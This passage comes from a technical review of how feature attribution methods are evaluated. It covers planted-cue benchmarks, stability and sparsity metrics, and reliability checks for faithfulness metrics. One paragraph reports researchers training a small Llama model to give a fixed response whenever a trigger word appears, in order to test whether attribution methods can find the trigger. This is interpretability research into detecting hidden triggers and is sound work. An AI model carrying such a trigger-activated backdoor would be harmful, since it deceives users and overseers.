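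These scores are best cases, because Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of each method, and the best of ten ways to combine the colour channels, using the same masks that they used for scoring. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both metrics when its baseline was black instead of the average colour. Samek, a co-author of the study, is also one of the inventors of LRP. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains much of its poor result, because its rank accuracy rose to 0.55 on large objects.

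The ranking conflicts with the randomisation tests, in which Guided Backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues criticise those tests for altering the model or the data. Their results are evidence against the idea that Guided Backpropagation only detects edges. An edge detector would have spread its scores over all the objects, but the method put 58% of its total on the object in question and 14% on the other objects.

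CLEVR-XAI still assumes that the network relies mainly on the object the question is about, although the network may need other objects to identify it. Arras and colleagues checked this assumption with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself, and found similar scores. But the check relies on the attribution methods being tested, so it is partly circular.

### Planting a cue in the training data

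Researchers can be surer of what a network uses if they plant a cue themselves. Yang and Kim (2019) built the BAM benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene, for a total of 100,000 images. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

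They checked that the networks used different parts of the image. Removing the object cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object must therefore matter more to the object network. BAM uses only such comparisons, because the exact importance of the object remains unknown. It has three scores, all based on the average attribution in the object's region:

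- The model contrast score is the average for the object network minus the average for the scene network.
- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's attribution for the region is lower with the pasted object than with the original scenery. Random regions score about 50%.
- The input independence rate uses a dog-shaped change that leaves the network's output almost the same. It is the share of images in which this change alters the region's attribution by less than 10%.

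Higher is better for all three metrics. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best on both rates, but plain gradients had a low contrast score. For most of the other methods, the harmless dog changed the attribution by more than 10% in over 80% of images. Grad-CAM did far better here than on CLEVR-XAI, perhaps because the pasted objects are a third to half the size of the image, so a coarse map is enough to locate them.

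BAM only tests for false positives, meaning high scores on unimportant features. Testing whether a method finds an important feature is harder, because a network may ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an earlier benchmark, in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. The benchmark's designers expected a correct heatmap to highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could do well using the animal alone, the background alone or both.

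Their solution is to make everything except the cue useless:

1. Keep each image's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the labels are random.
2. Add a cue, such as a watermark, to the images that now have the positive label.
3. Train a network and measure its accuracy on new images. Without the cue, the expected accuracy is at most the larger of r and 1 − r, so a network that does clearly better must be using the cue.
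4. Measure the share of the attribution that falls in the region F where the cue can appear:

Attr%(F) = Σᵢ∈F |aᵢ| / Σᵢ |aᵢ|

If r = 0.5 and accuracy is nearly perfect, this share should be close to 100%. The region has to include everywhere a cue can appear in any class, because a network can also use a cue's absence. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom, the network may use only the top.

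Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart similar bird species using five kinds of cue: a watermark, blur, noise, and changes in brightness or colour. About 70 of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. No attribution method consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the region containing the cue. SHAP did best, but when that region covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for an attribution spread evenly over the image. The methods were often better at detecting a network's reliance on the presence of a watermark than on its absence.

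They also tested attention weights on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, and the network reached 97% accuracy. These articles made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the attention. This is strong evidence against reading attention as a list of important words. The network may still have used the articles at that step, though, because each position already contained information from neighbouring words.

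### Shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in film reviews and online comments while keeping most of the original task. They made each data set 20% larger by copying some of the examples, inserting special words at random positions in the copies and setting the label according to a rule. Under the simplest rule, one word determines the label. Under another, the word counts only if a second special word is also present. Under a third, the order of two special words determines the label.

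Networks trained on the mixed data learned the cue and needed it to classify new texts that contained it. They were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while networks trained only on the original data were 50% accurate.

The main score is precision at k, the share of the k highest-scored words that belong to the cue, where k is the number of words in the cue. A second score, mean rank, measures how far down the ranking a reader must go to find all the words in the cue. The table gives precision on short film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

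| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but reduce each word's list of numbers to one score in different ways. Taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) worked almost perfectly for BERT, while taking the mean failed, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. A low score for "the gradient" may therefore be due to how the numbers were combined. All the results come from a single training run of each network.

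### Birds with removable parts

A planted cue shows which feature should rank first but not how the others should rank. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) estimates the importance of each part of an object by removing that part. Its dataset has cartoon-like images of 50 invented bird species, with 50,000 images for training and 500 for testing. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail.

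Half of the training images are missing a random number of parts, and every species that matches the remaining parts counts as a correct answer. Because the network was trained on birds with missing parts, the evaluator can remove a part, such as the beak, without retraining the network or filling the gap with grey.

The main score of correctness, single deletion, adds up the attribution within each part and compares the totals with the drops in the output when the parts are removed one at a time:

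single deletion = ½ + ½ × (average Spearman correlation between totals and drops)

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random attribution scores about 0.5.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The best of these, 0.79, corresponds to an average correlation of 0.58, and Input×Gradient is barely better than chance. The methods were better at identifying which parts mattered. On VGG-16, for example, Integrated Gradients scored 0.95 for completeness, which combines several checks of whether an explanation includes the important parts and leaves out the rest.

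Hesse and colleagues also average their scores into one number, but doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods. LIME's average is about 0.3 because their version only marks pixels as important or unimportant, so it gets 0 for two of the three components.

Single deletion assumes that each part acts alone, so the reference wrongly treats the beak and the tail as unimportant if either one alone is enough to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may mean one number per part is too simple to describe the network.

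### Models with a known mechanism

The strongest reference comes from a model whose calculations are simple enough to read. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanations, uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. The coefficients are the reference answer. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the six metrics that compare an attribution with these coefficients. Suppose the coefficients are (4, −2, 1, 0), the attribution is (3, 1, 2, 0), and the evaluator ranks features by size and looks at the top three.

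| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | The same, but the position must match | ⅓ |
| Sign agreement | The same, but the sign must match | ⅔ |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but both must match | ⅓ |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over all features | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the right order | ⅚ |

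Using the coefficients as the reference favours gradients, which are proportional to the coefficients in this model. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so it can rank the features differently from the coefficients even though it correctly describes their contributions, as in the earlier example of two investments.

Logistic regression has no interactions between features, but *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes neural networks that do. Lee and colleagues set the weights of these small networks by hand so that each behaves in a particular way. One network computes a weighted sum, for example. In another, one feature cancels the effect of a second, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. The score is usually the mean squared error between the attribution and a reference that they derive by setting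 inputs to a baseline, so lower is better. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data.

| Method | Weighted sum, hand-built | Cancelling, hand-built | Cancelling, trained | Logical OR, hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 |
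| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table attributes the weighted sum correctly, so this test cannot distinguish between them. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them probably comes from the estimation rather than the definition of importance.

Tests like these can also find software errors. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline backward through the network, had an average error of 62.9 on features it should have ignored because they had no effect on the predicted class. Lee and colleagues traced this to the widely used library Captum, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this mistake reduced the error to 0.

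### From small models to large ones

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test is also likely to fail harder ones. This makes easy tests a reasonable first filter, but Lee and colleagues found exceptions. Integrated Gradients had almost three times the error on the hand-built cancelling network as on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built network concentrates the cancellation in a few units whose gradients become zero, while a trained network spreads it over many.

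A method that succeeds on one model or type of cue may do poorly on another. On the same film reviews, Input×Gradient found every one-word cue in the LSTM but fewer than a third of them in BERT. In the LSTM, its precision on long reviews fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue needed a second word. On the bird images, Grad-CAM ranked the parts better than Integrated Gradients did in two networks and worse in the third.

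The largest model in these studies is the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which is small for a current language model. Lee and colleagues trained it to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and measured the share of the attribution that each method assigned to that word. Removing one word at a time assigned 100% to the trigger, compared with 67% for Shapley value sampling, 37% for LIME and 4% for Integrated Gradients. In a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned it more than 8%. Much of that drop may reflect the model's behaviour rather than the quality of the methods. One word that controls the whole response is also an unusually easy target. A more natural reference is a prompt with several passages, only one of which contains the answer.

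Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known cue and check that the attribution method finds it. Developers then don't have to assume that results from one architecture apply to another, but they still have to guess what kind of cue the real model might be using.

### When the true contributions are disputed

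As with the earlier model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, knowing exactly how a model works may not settle how much each feature contributed. Suppose a credit model multiplies an applicant's salary by 1 if the applicant is young and by 3 if the applicant is old. An old applicant with a salary of 1 gets a score of 3. If the baseline is a young applicant with no salary, there are at least three defensible answers:

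| Rule | Salary | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Give all the credit to salary and treat age as a setting | 3 | 0 |
| Remove one feature at a time | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 |

A benchmark has to choose one rule for dividing credit between interacting features, and its choice favours the methods that follow the same rule. In the hand-built XAI-Units network with such an interaction, Integrated Gradients has an error of 0.000 and Shapley value sampling 0.073. This suggests that the reference attributions follow a different rule from the Shapley value, so the higher error does not necessarily mean that Shapley value sampling is wrong.

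Masks have a similar problem. For a complex CLEVR-XAI question that asks about objects the same size as a shiny sphere, the mask could include only the sphere, the sphere and the other objects of its size, or every shiny object that the network might check to find the sphere. When Arras and colleagues tried all three kinds of mask, the mass accuracy of LRP rose from 0.82 with the narrowest to 0.91 with the broadest, and that of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.67 to 0.87. LRP's lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.04.

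The correct attribution for a planted cue is ambiguous when the rest of the image is also informative. If Zhou and colleagues keep 80% of the original labels (r = 0.8), a perfect network may use the watermark alone or combine it with the bird's appearance. They calculate that the watermark's share under the Shapley value can range from 1.5 − r to 1, which is 70% to 100% in this case. With random labels, r is 0.5, so the share must be 100%.

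## Measuring stability and concentration

Few real models have a known correct attribution to compare against. An evaluator can still measure an attribution's robustness and complexity, though good scores on both don't guarantee that it is correct. A loan applicant, for example, might reasonably expect the same explanation if their income were one dollar higher, and would find three reasons easier to read than three hundred.

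### Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate

Let a(x) be the attribution for input x. Yeh and colleagues, who proposed infidelity, paired it with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution within a distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖, over inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars usually stand for the square root of the sum of squares. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divided the change by the distance between the inputs, which gives the local Lipschitz estimate:

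L(x) = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over the same kind of neighbourhood

Lower values mean a more stable attribution. Suppose a(x) is (4, 2, 1, 0). A neighbour at a distance of 0.1 has the attribution (3.4, 2.8, 1, 0), so the change is 1.0 and the ratio of change to distance is 10. A second neighbour, at a distance of 0.02, has the attribution (4.3, 1.6, 1, 0), so the change is 0.5 and the ratio is 25. If no other neighbour has a larger change or ratio, max-sensitivity is 1.0, from the first neighbour, and the Lipschitz estimate is 25, from the second.

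Nobody can test every neighbour, so both numbers are estimates that may miss the worst case. Yeh and colleagues sampled neighbours at random. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser that chose each new neighbour based on the results so far, with at most 200 attributions per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP. For COMPAS, whose features are categories, they instead compared each defendant with similar defendants in the test set.

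In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph lowered a classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different.

Neither metric has an ideal value, and both depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying an attribution by ten multiplies both results by ten, which is why *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that the results are hard to compare across methods. Rescaling every attribution to the same length before computing the metrics removes this problem.

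Some studies report the average change as well as the largest. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested three attribution methods on 32 data sets. In one group of models, occlusion had an average sensitivity of 0.27 but a max-sensitivity of 72.6. The exact sizes are doubtful, because some maxima reported for LIME are lower than the matching averages, which is impossible if both come from the same perturbations.

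### Entropy, Gini and counts

Complexity metrics usually start from each feature's share of the total, pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|. Bhatt and colleagues defined complexity as the entropy of these shares:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is 0 when one feature has the whole score and ln d when all d features have equal shares. (Efficient MPRT also uses entropy, but of a histogram of the scores.) Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, used the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest:

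Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ p₍ₖ₎ × (d − k + ½) / d

A higher Gini index means a more concentrated attribution. The third kind of metric counts the features whose scores exceed a threshold.

The attribution (7, 1, 1, 1) is concentrated, and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) is even. The first has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94, and its Gini index is 1 − 2 × (0.1 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 + 0.7 × 0.125) = 0.45.

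| Measure | Concentrated | Even | Simpler if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.94 | 1.39 | Lower |
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0 | Higher |
| Features with a share above 0.05 | 4 | 4 | Lower |
| Features with a share above 0.2 | 1 | 4 | Lower |
| Features with a share above 0.3 | 1 | 0 | Lower |

The count can therefore favour either attribution or neither, depending on the threshold. Hurley and Rickard (2008) criticise such counts for this reason in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. They checked fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met all six. One criterion is that multiplying every value by a constant should not change the measured sparsity.

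Entropy and Gini also respond differently to the number of features. Adding four features with a score of 0 to the concentrated attribution leaves its entropy at 0.94 but raises its Gini index to 0.725. A black border around an image can have this effect. Chalasani and colleagues note that MNIST digits, which are mostly black, give high Gini values with any model, so they report the change in Gini between models. Splitting every feature into two equal halves instead leaves Gini at 0.45 but raises entropy to 1.63. In Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, entropy correlated with the number of features at 0.71. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for tabular data, rescales entropy to run from 0 to 1.

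Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed effective complexity, which, unlike these measures, requires querying the model. It is the smallest number of top-scored features that must be held fixed to keep the expected prediction error below a tolerance while the others vary. On one news excerpt, three methods each gave 25 words a nonzero score, so counting those words could not distinguish the methods. Effective complexity was 17 for the gradient, 13 for Input×Gradient and 6 for Integrated Gradients. When Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez kept those words and replaced the rest with random ones, the classifier gave the same answer 77%, 75% and 76% of the time, respectively. The six words from Integrated Gradients therefore supported the prediction about as well as the gradient's 17.

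The term "effective complexity" now refers to two different metrics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) uses it for just the number of attribution scores above a threshold, while *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that process documents, uses a version that requires querying the model.

### Good scores for bad attributions

An attribution that returns (1, 0, 0, 0) for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, an entropy of 0 and the highest Gini index possible with four features. It gets the best possible scores for both stability and simplicity without using the model. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant attribution is optimal for max-sensitivity. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) treats a very small Lipschitz value as a fault because the explanation then responds too little to the input.

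Like stability, simplicity is not evidence that an attribution is correct. For the earlier model s = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the correct attribution (4, 2, 1, 0) has an entropy of 0.96. The attribution (0, 0, 0, 7) is simpler, with an entropy of 0, but it assigns everything to x₄, which the model ignores.

The model affects both kinds of score too. Chalasani and colleagues trained networks on deliberately altered images so that small changes would not fool them. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients by 0.081. The attribution method was the same, so the gain came from the model. Lin and colleagues studied methods that remove features and proved that if a model's output changes slowly with its input, its output with features removed also changes slowly, at least when the values replacing those features do not depend on the remaining ones. Attributions computed from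 those outputs are then stable.

When the model changes abruptly, a faithful attribution may have to change abruptly too. Consider s = max(x₁, x₂) at two neighbouring inputs, (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00). The output is 1.01 at both. The gradient is (0, 1) at the first input and (1, 0) at the second, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 100. Both gradients are correct, because a small increase in the smaller feature has no effect on the output. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley attribution moves only from (0.50, 0.51) to (0.51, 0.50), a ratio of 1. The Shapley value is far more stable here because it measures the features' contributions relative to the baseline, not the effect of small changes to the input.

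Instability can still be a warning sign. Yeh and colleagues showed that if an attribution varies much more than the model does, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. They also found that SmoothGrad's averaging can improve both scores. For plain gradients on MNIST, it cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, but that an attribution averaged over a neighbourhood may describe the neighbourhood better than it describes the input itself. Anyone can also increase the amount of smoothing, and according to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), doubling the width of the noise halves the upper limit on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant.

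Results for LIME suggest that stability and correctness are only loosely related. In Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, LIME was generally the most stable of three methods and the least faithful, although the faithfulness test favoured occlusion because both remove one feature at a time. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found that LIME was the least robust method but the most accurate on models simple enough to supply a reference answer.

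### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

If a perturbation changes the model's prediction from "dog" to "cat", the explanation should change too. Bhatt and colleagues limited their version of max-sensitivity to neighbours with the same output. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) later built a benchmark around this condition in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*. It discards every image pair for which the model's top class changes, and reports how many pairs remain.

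The suite uses five changes that real images undergo: a rotation of 15 degrees, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. For each remaining pair, it compares the two attribution maps with SSIM, Spearman's rank correlation and the overlap of their top 100 values, which is the number in both lists divided by the number in either. The combined score averages the three, after rescaling the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1.

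Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested four attribution methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The table gives the ImageNet averages, with the rank correlation converted back to its usual scale. GradientSHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Combined score |
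|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.206 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.140 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.164 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The order was the same on the other two data sets, where Grad-CAM scored 0.717 (CIFAR-10) and 0.671 (COCO). LIME's feature rankings before and after the change were close to unrelated, scoring 0.58 on the rescaled measure, where 0.5 means no relationship. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar nevertheless say that LIME preserves the ranking comparatively well.

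Grad-CAM's lead is partly due to its coarseness. It enlarges a 7 × 7 grid to the size of the image, which smooths away small differences. The suite also compares maps pixel by pixel without undoing the rotation or shift. If a dog moves 20 pixels and the heatmap correctly moves with it, the score falls, though less for a blurry map than for a sharp one. This comparison may partly explain why the average score was lower for geometric changes (0.497) than for changes in brightness or noise (0.557).

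On CIFAR-10 and COCO, the filter removed more than 99% of pairs for each of the shift, the brightness change and the compression, partly because the networks were not fine-tuned for these data sets. The comparison of geometric and other changes therefore mostly compares rotation with noise. The reported figures also conflict. On average, 63.3% of ImageNet pairs passed the filter, but the highest pass rates given for the five changes average only 41%. Grad-CAM's ImageNet scores range from 0.790 to 0.829 across architectures, yet their average is given as 0.722. The large differences between methods are more credible than the exact values or the finding that the method matters more than the architecture.

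A model can predict the same top class for two inputs but compute that prediction differently. Its confidence could fall from 95% to 40% and the pair would still pass the filter. Even the output can stay the same while the computation changes, as in the max model, whose gradient reverses while its output stays at 1.01. The filter removes one legitimate cause of change, but the remaining instability may still come from the model.

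### When stability and simplicity should count

These scores are most useful for choosing between attributions that are about equally faithful. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues measured an infidelity of 0.24 and a max-sensitivity of 0.93 for Integrated Gradients. Adding SmoothGrad changed these to 0.23 and 0.48. The smoothed version is the better choice because it is about half as sensitive and its infidelity is no higher.

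The attribution computed to minimise infidelity had an infidelity of 0.04, but its max-sensitivity of 1.33 was the worst in the comparison. Rejecting it for that reason would give stability more weight than a large difference in faithfulness. Averaging all the scores has the same problem, since a constant attribution to a single feature gets the best possible score on everything except faithfulness.

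For a tie-break, every method must also use the same model, inputs, features and perturbations, and all attributions must be on a common scale. Methods that sample at random, such as LIME, should also be run several times on the unchanged input, because part of their measured sensitivity may be sampling noise.

How much the tie-break should count depends on the reader. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to learn about the modelled phenomenon, such as a disease, needs the evidence that the model uses consistently. In that case, they argue, the explanation should be at least as stable as the model. Simplicity matters most when a person has to read the explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez intend their metrics for choosing a few explanations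 to include in a user study, which can then test whether the shorter ones are easier to understand.

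## Testing whether the metrics themselves are reliable

Two faithfulness metrics can disagree about which explanation of a prediction is best. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain a classifier's output for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked occlusion first and LIME last. A metric that counts how many top-scored words must be removed before the classifier's prediction changes ranked LIME first and occlusion last.

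A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Checking this for a faithfulness metric would require the correct attributions, which nobody has for an ordinary network. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results, which researchers can check without knowing the correct attributions. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because a metric can be consistently wrong, like bathroom scales that always add five kilos.

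### Reliability tests from psychology

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Psychologists ask whether different raters get similar results when they give a person the same set of tests. In the analogy, each image is a rater, each attribution method is a test, and the metric supplies the scores.

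The study used one classifier with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and all 10,000 test images. The attribution methods were gradient saliency, Input×Gradient, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP. An edge detector served as a control. The metrics were AOPC in MoRF and LeRF order, and the correlation between pixels' scores and the drops in output when each pixel is removed on its own.

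To find out whether the images agreed on which methods were best, they used Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of attribution methods and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat a metric as unreliable if its alpha is below 0.65.

| Metric | α, mean colour as replacement | α, random colours as replacement |
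|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The highest value in the study, 0.48, means that rankings from different images disagreed 52% as much as random rankings would. The value fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent across images than those of the real methods. The average scores were precise because there were many images, but the method with the best average may be a poor choice for a particular image. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in which methods suit which images.

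Tomsett and colleagues then tested whether the metrics agreed by correlating each method's scores on two metrics across the images. The correlation between MoRF and the single-pixel metric ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for gradient saliency. Two versions of MoRF that differed only in whether they replaced pixels with the mean colour or with random colours had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77.

The correlations between MoRF and LeRF ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, but these seem to compare the raw drops in output. A large drop is good in MoRF and bad in LeRF, so a positive correlation means that the two metrics disagree. Fragile images could explain this, since the classifier's output falls on them whichever pixels are removed first. Another check measures whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together across images, and counts this as a sign of reliability. The average correlation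 was between 0.13 and 0.67, but fragile images could inflate this too.

LeRF also reversed MoRF's overall ranking of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a metric should look for ways to trick it like this. Their results come from one small network, so they show only that these metrics can be unreliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) has since adopted two of the tests.

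### MetaQuantus: small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed the kind of reliability score given earlier for the three versions of the MPRT. Their framework, MetaQuantus, works as follows:

1. Make a small change that leaves the predicted class the same, for example by adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel or multiplying each weight by a random number very close to 1.
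2. Make a large change that alters the predicted class, using much stronger noise.
3. Recompute the attributions and the metric's scores after each change, and repeat this several times.
4. Rate the metric from 0 to 1 on four criteria and average them.

| | After a small change | After a large change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Average p-value, which is high if the scores look alike before and after | 1 minus the average p-value |
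| Rankings | Share of methods that keep their rank | Share of scores that get worse |

For pixel flipping with changes to the weights, the four results on ImageNet were 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, averaging 0.774. The next table combines the changes to the input and to the weights. The last two columns are the ranking criteria.

| Metric | Overall | Same rank after a small change | Worse score after a large change |
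|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| MPRT | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Gini index | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Random Logit | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

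Two useless metrics provide a baseline for these numbers. A metric that always returns the same value gets 1 on both criteria for small changes and 0 on both for large ones, for an overall score of 0.5. A metric that returns random numbers would average about 0.46 with the three attribution methods in this experiment. Faithfulness correlation scores between the two. Its ranks stayed the same after a trivial change about a third of the time, as they would if the three methods were ordered at random. Sampling noise may be part of the cause, because the metric draws random sets of features.

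Most good metrics also cannot reach a perfect score of 1. If a small change only adds random noise to the scores, the p-values average about 0.5, which limits the overall score to about 0.88.

Across four image data sets, the randomisation and robustness metrics scored highest and the complexity metrics lowest. Localisation metrics reacted weakly to large changes, probably because the marked region often fills much of the image, so even a scattered attribution gets a good score. They did better on a data set with smaller regions. The pointing game is at a further disadvantage because each result is either a hit or a miss, and a tie counts as a failure to react.

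The requirement that a large change should worsen the score is questionable. If scrambling the weights produced a network with very stable attributions, the Max-sensitivity score should improve, but MetaQuantus would penalize the metric for this. Similarly, a method that accurately describes the scrambled network should get as good a faithfulness score as before. Hedström and colleagues stress that reliability does not imply validity. They advise against dropping faithfulness metrics because of these results, since such metrics carry information about the model that a simple measure like entropy lacks.

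### Diagnosticity: telling explanations from random scores

Chan and colleagues take another approach, which is to give a metric pairs of explanations where one is almost certainly better. Diagnosticity is the probability that the metric F chooses correctly:

diagnosticity(F) = P(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

In each pair, explanation u comes from LIME, occlusion, gradients or Integrated Gradients, and explanation v gives each word a random score. In some pairs v may be more faithful than u, but if the chance of that is below ε for every pair, the estimate is off by less than ε.

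The test used three text data sets and two classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network, with 8,000 pairs created for each combination. Random guessing without ties would score 50%.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlation version) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
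| Correlation of scores with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric ties on most pairs because removing one word seldom changes the model's answer. Ties don't count as correct choices, so its low score doesn't mean it is systematically wrong. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because these metrics are the most diagnostic and need few runs of the model.

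Even so, these two metrics failed to score the real explanation above the random one in about a quarter of the pairs. Some of these failures may be due to poor explanations rather than poor metrics. Chan and colleagues included gradients averaged over the numbers that represent each word, a variant that did poorly at finding planted words in BERT. The pairs also slightly favour comprehensiveness, because occlusion and comprehensiveness both delete words. Finally, telling real explanations from random scores is an easy test. An evaluator usually has to choose between two established methods, and a metric that passes this test may not show which of them is better.

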